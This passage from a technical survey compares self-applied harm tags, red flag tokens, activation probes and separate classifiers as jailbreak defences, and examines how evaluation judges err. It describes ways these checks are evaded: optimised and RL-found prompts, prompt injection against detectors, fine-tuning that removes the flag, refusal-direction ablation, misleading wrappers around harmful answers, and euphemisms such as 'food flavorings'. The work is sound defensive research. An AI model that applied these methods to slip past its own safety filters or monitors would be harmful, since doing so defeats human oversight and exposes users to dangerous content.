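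| Detector | Optimised string, white-box | RLbreaker, black-box |
|---|---|---|
| Second query | 99% | 82% |
| Llama Guard | 100% | 74% |
| Quoting detector | 8% | 0% |
| Summarising detector | 9% | 0% |

RLbreaker, which trains a program to search for effective prompts, misled the second query in 82% of cases without access to its weights. The second query did much better under static attacks, when Phute and colleagues' models flagged 98% of harmful answers. In normal use, however, the second query reads only the model's answer, so an attacker would first have to get the model to write the misleading text. The 82% is therefore not an attack success rate for a complete system.

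The low rates for the trained detectors are also less certain than they look. In the test with two-part prompts, at least 32% of the prompts must have got past the quoting detector, so the 8% from attacking it alone can't be its worst case. For the summarising detector, the search aimed at one fixed reply, which restated the harmful goal and then declared it acceptable. The search didn't try to make the detector misunderstand the goal, which would also defeat it and may be easier. Tramèr and colleagues found this kind of mismatch between what an attack optimises for and what counts as success in many tests of classifiers.

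Wang and colleagues also tried prompt injection, adding text to distract the detector from its task. This made the quoting detector let through 21 of 100 harmful requests and the summarising detector 17.

Even so, training seems to help a lot. Llama Guard and the two trained detectors were all based on Llama 2 7B, so model size can't explain the gap between them. Wang and colleagues attribute the gap partly to having the detector identify the harmful part or intention before it reaches a verdict, but the training data also differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate this effect. A model that tags its own answers could do the same by briefly naming any harm in the answer before writing the tag, which would take a few more tokens.

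Another countermeasure is to use both detectors and block a prompt if either flags it. In tests on GPT-3.5 with attack prompts prepared against the model alone, this cut TAP's success rate to 10%. The system answered 94.7% of ordinary prompts, compared with 97.5% with only the summarising detector. The adaptive tests didn't include this combination. An attacker would have to evade both detectors, but they may well make the same mistakes because they share a base model and a source of training labels.

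### Fine-tuning that removes the tag

A customer who fine-tunes a model through the provider's interface to undo its safety training may also remove the tag. If a model trained with Self-Guard stopped writing tags, a filter that blocks untagged answers would block all its output, which is inconvenient but safe. If fine-tuning removed the red flag token, a filter based on the token's probability would release everything, because that probability would always be low.

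Xhonneux and colleagues tested a way to restore the flag after an attacker fine-tunes the model. They first trained the flag into a LoRA adapter for Llama 3.2 3B. They then fine-tuned the original model on about 100 harmful requests with compliant answers, as an attacker might, and attached the adapter afterwards. Because the adapter is added last, the attacker's training can't alter it. The provider can also apply the adapter more than once to strengthen its effect.

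The results are curves of the true positive rate against the false positive rate at different thresholds. The adapter restored a significant part of the protection, but a provider who wanted to catch more harmful answers still had to accept more false flags. Adversarial training, stored and reattached in the same way, also gave good protection, but it has no threshold, so the provider can't adjust the balance as finely. The two adapters worked well together.

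This test also provides the main evidence for letting the flag appear anywhere. A flag in the first position did as well as a movable one against prefilling and repeated sampling. After the harmful fine-tuning, the first-position flag's curve was much worse, and applying its adapter several times didn't help. This may be because the fine-tuning mainly changed how the model responds to a harmful request at the start of its answer, while harmful text further on remained recognisable.

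The harmful examples taught the model to comply, but Xhonneux and colleagues did not choose them to defeat the flag. A customer who expected the adapter could try to train the model to express harmful content in a form that was not in the flag's training data. The test also used only 159 harmless prompts, so even a result with no false flags would be compatible with a true false-flag rate of almost 2%, which is high for a service with millions of users.

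### Attackers who hold the weights

Although a flag gives no protection against someone who has the model's weights, Xhonneux and colleagues ran two white-box attacks to test how far the association between the flag and harmful text holds.

The first attack, called ablation, removed the refusal direction from the model's internal states at every layer and token, which leaves the model largely unable to refuse. The attack failed on Llama 3.2 3B, which still flagged its harmful answers, but succeeded on Mistral 7B and Phi 3.5.

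The Llama result agrees with Zhao and colleagues' finding that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately. The other two results suggest that a trained flag can still depend partly on the refusal direction. Xhonneux and colleagues suggest that the attack's many settings or differences in the models' earlier safety training may explain these results. Unfamiliar text is an unlikely explanation, because they had used ablation to produce the harmful answers in the training data.

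The other white-box attack added ten artificial tokens to the input and adjusted their numerical representations over 70 steps to make an agreeable reply likely. It was effective at getting coherent answers from Mistral, but on Llama it often damaged the text so much that the success rate is hard to interpret. An attacker who can only type words can't make these changes, so this result doesn't predict how the flag would perform on a hosted service.

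None of the attacks reported by Xhonneux and colleagues searched for an input that keeps the flag's probability low. The artificial tokens were meant to produce an agreeable reply, the ablation to remove the ability to refuse, and prefilling and repeated sampling to get an answer. Xhonneux and colleagues left out optimised suffixes because these couldn't break even the original Llama model. Suffixes alone would therefore probably produce few harmful answers, but a suffix might still suppress the flag when another jailbreak has already produced the answer. A test of the reset token came closer to answering this, because the search for an attack penalised that token's probability.

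White-box attacks also matter for hosted models if the weights are public, because attackers can prepare prompts on their own copy and then send them to the provider. If the flag is stored in an adapter, a company could partly address this by publishing the base model and keeping the adapter private, so that attackers had no exact copy to practise on. Attackers could still train a similar flag using the published method, so keeping the adapter private would help only to the extent that attacks on one flag fail against another.

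## Measuring self-labels and comparing them with separate classifiers

The measured success rate of attacks on a tagged model depends partly on how researchers score the answers. Two teams could test the same tag on the same answers and get very different results if they disagree about which answers are harmful or what counts as blocking one.

### What counts as a successful attack

Some studies count every response to a harmful question as a successful attack unless the model refused or a filter flagged the response. This penalises a tag for correctly passing harmless answers. Reviewers found such answers among those that Self-Guard had released. In the answers that Mishra and colleagues collected from seven models, at least 93% of the replies to prompts labelled malicious were safe. A perfect tag would flag at most 7% of those replies, so scoring it by the prompts' labels would give it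 a true positive rate of at most 7%.

The opposite error is to count every flag as a successful defence, which gives a perfect score to a filter that blocks everything. The timing of the flag matters too. In one test of Anthropic's filters against jailbreaks, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (*Constitutional Classifiers++*, 2026) judged the harmfulness of the complete answer, but counted the attack as stopped if the filter flagged it at any point. They note that this may underestimate the attack success rate, presumably because a user who sees the answer streamed could read something harmful before the flag.

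Studies also use different thresholds for counting an answer as harmful. *SoK: Evaluating Jailbreak Guardrails for Large Language Models* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a separate survey from the 2026 *SoK*, had GPT-4o rate answers from 1 to 5 and counted only a 5 as a successful attack. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) had people rate answers from 1 to 5 and counted 3 or higher as harmful. An answer that gives most of the requested instructions with a disclaimer could therefore count as a successful attack in the second study but not in the first.

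### Errors by automated judges

Researchers usually have a model score the answers, and that model makes its own mistakes. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes an early check with 100 prompts and answers. GPT-4 agreed with the majority of three experts on 88% of them, but the researchers chose Llama Guard as their judge because it had the lowest false positive rate.

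Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, ran a larger check on 596 answers that three people had already labelled. He compared a classifier from the HarmBench test collection, trained for this task, with three small chat models prompted to act as judges. Precision is the share of a judge's flags that are correct, and recall is another name for the true positive rate. The last column, calculated from Gao's figures, shows the attack success rate that each judge's labels would give for the same answers.

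| Judge | Precision | Recall | Reported success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of three people | – | – | 45% |
| HarmBench classifier | 83.5% | 97.4% | 53% |
| Phi 3.5 mini | 81.0% | 64.8% | 36% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 94.0% | 17.4% | 8% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 88.9% | 5.9% | 3% |

With Qwen 2.5 7B as the judge, even a useless tag would look good, because the judge misses more than four fifths of the harmful answers. Gao recommends multiplying the reported rate by the judge's precision. This works for the HarmBench classifier, whose 53% becomes 44%, but it makes the Qwen figure slightly worse. A full correction also has to divide by recall:

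true rate = reported rate × precision / recall.

Precision and recall have to come from a human-labelled sample of the same test, since both can change with the attack and the model.

Gao then tried to mislead the judges by adding harmless wording, such as an educational introduction or a fictional frame, around answers each judge had correctly flagged, without removing any harmful text. At least one of four such wrappers changed the verdict for 57% to 100% of the answers, depending on the chat model. Adding only the sentence "I'm sorry, but I cannot help with that request" changed it for 39% to 88%. The HarmBench classifier changed its verdict on only 3.4%, but a search that used the classifier's weights to find a misleading suffix succeeded on 21 of 30 answers. Two people checked 80 of the changed verdicts, and after Gao settled five disagreements, all 80 answers still counted as harmful.

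The chat models had no training as judges, much like a model that labels its own answer without tag training. The result gives some reason to expect that training makes a tag harder to mislead with surface wording, though Gao didn't test tags. He also used only one dataset and small open models and did not tune the judges' prompts, and two of the chat models had correctly flagged only 47 and 16 answers.

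Schwinn and colleagues found much worse results for trained judges. They ran five attacks on four open-weight models, using 100 harmful requests from HarmBench. People then labelled 6,642 of the answers that one judge, StrongREJECT, had flagged as harmful. They considered 5,205 of these (78%) harmless. These figures follow the paper's published counts, because its percentages for harmful and harmless are swapped. On a balanced sample of 2,746 answers, four other judges did only slightly better than chance on average, including the HarmBench classifier, which was right 90% of the time in Gao's study.

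The way the sample was selected probably explains part of this difference. StrongREJECT had flagged every answer in it as harmful, but only half of them were. A judge that always agreed with StrongREJECT would therefore be right exactly half the time on this sample, however well it did on ordinary refusals. The study shows that a positive verdict on an attacked model deserves little trust, but not that judges are useless on all answers. It also can't show how often judges miss harm, because people didn't label the answers that StrongREJECT had judged harmless.

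A judge's false positives most inflate the measured success of attacks that make many attempts. Best-of-N, which sends up to 10,000 altered versions of a request, had the highest reported success rate in one comparison by Schwinn and colleagues, but the lowest after they corrected for the judge's precision. In a hypothetical case, a judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000 would record about ten successes per request for such an attack, even if the model never wrote anything harmful. Tags that correctly marked those answers as harmless would be counted as errors.

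Using several judges doesn't reliably solve the problem. Schwinn and colleagues found requests on which the judges were almost unanimous and usually wrong. Collecting several positive verdicts for each request helped more, because they are less likely to all be false.

### How much the answer helps a classifier

The study by Mishra and colleagues, published in October 2026, scores each answer by what it contains, which makes it a better test of the claim that seeing the answer helps. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite labelled 41,944 answers and found 3.66% of them harmful. Two people also labelled 1,050 answers. They agreed with each other on 92.6% of them, and their rates of agreement with Gemini were 92.6% and 95.4%. Even so, one marked 103 answers as harmful and the other 161, so the measured rate of harm depends a good deal on who does the labelling.

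The researchers trained five classifiers on prompts with their answers, then tested them on prompts with and without the answers. AUPRC, the area under the precision–recall curve, measures how well a classifier ranks harmful answers above harmless ones. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores about 0.036, the share of harmful answers in the test set.

| Classifier | AUPRC, prompt only | AUPRC, with answer | Precision, prompt only | Precision, with answer |
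|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.444 | 0.683 | 46.5% | 64.4% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 0.459 | 0.646 | 45.9% | 61.3% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.052 | 0.885 | 7.1% | 74.9% |
| WildGuard | 0.379 | 0.685 | 49.0% | 57.6% |
| LAYA | 0.510 | 0.706 | 47.8% | 60.3% |

Every classifier improved when given the answer as well as the prompt, but the size of the gain is uncertain because none was trained on prompts alone. Llama Guard 3 in particular seems to have learned to rely on the answer, so its score without one is weak evidence of how well a prompt filter could do.

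With the first 30% of the answer, the classifiers reached about 85% to 95% of their AUPRC on the full answer, and four of the five had made most of their gain by the 10% point. Llama Guard 3's AUPRC rose from 0.05 to about 0.78 after 30% and 0.885 at the end. The first words often show whether a model is refusing, which is enough to classify many ordinary answers but not one that turns harmful later. A live filter also can't place a check at 30%, because the answer's length isn't known until it ends.

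### From test results to live traffic

Test sets contain a far higher share of harmful answers than ordinary traffic does, so flags look more reliable in testing than they would be in use. Suppose a model writes 1,000,000 answers and 1 in 1,000 is harmful. The tag flags 95% of the harmful answers and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones.

| | Answers | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 1,000 | 950 |
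| Harmless | 999,000 | 9,990 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,940 |

Only 950 of the 10,940 flags, or about 9%, are right. In general, if h is the share of harmful answers, t the true positive rate and f the false positive rate, the share of correct flags is

h × t / (h × t + (1 − h) × f).

When harm is this rare, reducing the false positive rate f increases the share of flags that are correct far more than raising t does. Even if the tag caught every harmful answer, only 9% of the answers it flagged would be harmful, whereas cutting f to 0.01% would raise that share to 90%.

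The best classifier in the study by Mishra and colleagues had a precision of 74.9% and a recall of 87.6%, which imply a false positive rate of about 1.1%. By the same calculation, if 1 in 1,000 answers were harmful instead of 1 in 28, its precision would fall to about 7.5% with the same recall and false positive rate.

A provider can deal with this by using the tag to decide which answers get a second check. Suppose the second check has the same two rates as the tag, makes independent mistakes, and reads only the 10,940 flagged answers. It would keep about 903 of the correct flags and 100 of the false ones, so 90% of the remaining flags would be right. The second check would run on only 1.1% of traffic, but it would let through about 48 harmful answers that the tag had flagged.

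### Checking before or after the answer

Wang, Ji and colleagues tested three guard models on the request alone and on the request together with the answer. The second setup is like an end tag, which a model writes after both the request and its answer are in view. Without a guard, nine attacks against Llama 3 8B succeeded 23.7% of the time on average.

| Guard model | Success rate, request only | Success rate, with answer |
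|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 22.7% | 22.5% |
| WildGuard | 14.3% | 15.8% |
| GuardReasoner | 13.5% | 14.1% |

Guards that read the answer as well as the request didn't stop more attacks overall, but they produced fewer false positives. On 1,000 harmless prompts that look harmful, WildGuard wrongly flagged more than 10% when it read only the request and fewer than 5% when it also read the answer. But reading the answer took longer, and blocking a request at the start can save the time the model would have spent answering.

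One attack, X-Teaming, accounts for much of these averages. It plans a conversation over several turns and revises the plan according to the system's replies. It succeeded 91% of the time without a guard and 95% with WildGuard checking the answers. Over the other eight attacks, checking the answers with WildGuard cut the average success rate from 15.2% to 5.9%. A filter that judges each answer well can apparently still fail when the harm builds up over a conversation, which the tests of Self-Guard and the red flag token did not cover.

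The survey also measures security by the share of attacks that pass the guard, but this share is hard to compare between guard positions. When WildGuard read only the request, it passed 35.2% of the attack prompts, but the model refused most of those. When WildGuard read the answers, the share was 15.8%, the same as the attack success rate, so this figure seems to count only harmful answers that got through.

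Most guards in the survey added about half a second or less to harmless requests. GuardReasoner, which reasons before giving a verdict, was among the slowest and used the most memory. The survey did not include self-applied tags, which need no second model in memory.

### Estimating risk from the model's output probabilities

*ProbGuard* (Huang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) combines features of a tag and a separate classifier. Its guard is a second model that uses the user's prompt and the probabilities the first model gives to possible next tokens to estimate how likely the answer is to turn out unsafe.

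To create a training example, the researchers stop a model after a few tokens and have it continue 16 times from the same point. A judging model labels each continuation safe or unsafe. If it labels four unsafe, the target is 25%. The guard receives the 50 most probable tokens at each step, weighted by their probabilities, and learns to predict that target. Sixteen continuations give only a rough estimate of the risk. If the true risk is 50%, the target will typically be off by about 12 percentage points.

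The estimate is useful if it is calibrated, meaning that about a fifth of the answers with a 20% estimate turn out unsafe. The red flag token's probability can't be read as such an estimate. Huang and colleagues measured the Brier score, the average squared difference between the estimate and the target. After ten tokens from Qwen3 8B, on one set of prompts, ProbGuard scored 0.014 and the best of 13 other methods scored 0.115. They also tried two untrained forms of self-labelling. The model's stated estimate scored 0.152, and the probability it gave to "true" scored 0.256.

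Much of ProbGuard's lead probably comes from its training targets. The other methods were not trained to predict this judge's verdicts, and many of them were designed to label text rather than predict how it would continue. A version of ProbGuard that read ordinary tokens instead of probabilities scored 0.016, almost as well as the full version. Developers could therefore try training a self-applied tag on the same kind of target, so that its probability would match the risk.

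Huang and colleagues also tested whether ProbGuard could stop six kinds of jailbreak after ten tokens. The attacks' average success rate fell from 53.8% to 0.8% on one set of 100 requests and from 37.8% to 0.7% on another. With Llama Guard 3, also limited to ten tokens, the rates were 3.7% and 1.2%. But none of the attacks was designed to evade ProbGuard, for example by asking for a long harmless opening, and the comparison doesn't include false positive rates. The success rates without a defence may also be too high, because GPT-5 scored the answers. In a separate test, it flagged 41% of the answers that a dataset's annotators considered safe.

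### What Anthropic and OpenAI describe using

Anthropic's first system, in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), used one classifier for the prompt and another for the answer. It raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on a sample of 5,000 conversations and added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model.

Cunningham and colleagues later found that attackers could get past the output classifier because it didn't see the prompt. For instance, attackers told the model to call dangerous chemicals "food flavorings". Anthropic replaced the two classifiers with one that reads the answer together with the prompt. Testers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts against the old design and two in 226,000 against the new one, about half the rate. With only two weaknesses found in the new design, the difference could be chance, but it is consistent with the finding that a judge is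 easier to mislead when it reads only the answer.

The next version added a linear probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal states as the model writes. At each token, the probe multiplies the numbers in those states by learned weights, adds the results and converts the total into a probability. Like a self-applied tag, it uses what the model has already computed. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters.

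They train the probe on scores averaged over 16 consecutive tokens, so that one stray high reading doesn't stop an answer. Their loss also gives most weight to the positions where the probe is most confident of harm, so the probe can treat a harmless opening as harmless even if the answer later turns harmful. Red flag training instead rewards early flags, which may lead to earlier warnings but makes the model's task less clear-cut.

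Their comparison of the probe with separate classifiers is unusually fair because they trained them all on largely the same data, set each to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations, and tested them on about 7,000 exchanges from human attackers. The probe stopped more attacks than the smaller of two classifiers and nearly as many as the larger one, which they fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. However, it flagged more harmless scientific requests. This is good evidence that a model's internal signal can compete with a separate classifier, but it doesn't show that the model would write an equally accurate tag.

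In the final system, the probe checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to the larger classifier, and the system then combines their scores. Anthropic ran this for a month on live traffic for Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a shadow deployment, which normally means the verdicts don't affect users. The probe passed on about 5.5% of the traffic, and the whole system flagged 0.05%. Even if every flag was wrong, the false positive rate would be about a twentieth of the rate in the invented example. The system needed 3.5% as much computation as the older two-classifier design. In about 1,700 hours of testing, attackers found one serious weakness, but no single method that got detailed answers to all eight target questions.

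According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI also uses two stages. A fast classifier first checks whether content concerns a dangerous field such as biology, and a second classifier that uses more compute examines it only if necessary. Neither company's system, as described, includes a tag that the model writes itself. These two examples don't show whether other providers use such tags, or whether these companies use them elsewhere.

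### Updating the filter and combining judges

| | Self-applied tag | Probe | Separate classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra computation | A few tokens, or almost none if the program reads a probability | Almost none | Running a second model |
| Earliest useful check | During the answer, or at the end for an end tag | During the answer | Before the answer |
| What an update changes | The main model or an adapter | The probe | The classifier |
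| After replacing the main model | Train again | Train again | Usually reusable |

A separate classifier is the easiest to update because the provider can train it on new jailbreaks without changing how the main model answers ordinary questions. Changing how the main model applies tags means fine-tuning it and checking that its answers haven't become worse, unless the tagging is stored in a replaceable adapter. A probe is quick to train but tied to one model's internal states. Huang and colleagues trained a guard on the internal states of Qwen3 8B and couldn't use it on Llama or Gemma.

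A provider can also combine these methods, and the benefit depends on whether they miss the same answers. If a tag and a classifier each miss 10% of harmful answers, together they could miss anywhere from none to 10%, or 1% if their mistakes are independent. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's scores correlated less with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other. Averaging the scores of the probe and the larger classifier also stopped more attacks than averaging those of the two classifiers, at the same refusal rate on ordinary conversations. They chose the weights on the test data, which somewhat favours every combination, but equal weights worked almost as well for the combination that included the probe.

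This supports the claim by Xhonneux and colleagues that a model's own signal can catch what a classifier misses. A written tag may be less independent than a probe, because an attacker can use the prompt to tell the model what to write but cannot set a probe's reading as directly. Researchers could test this by replacing the probe's score with the tag's probability and repeating the comparison at the same refusal rate, with attacks that target the tag.
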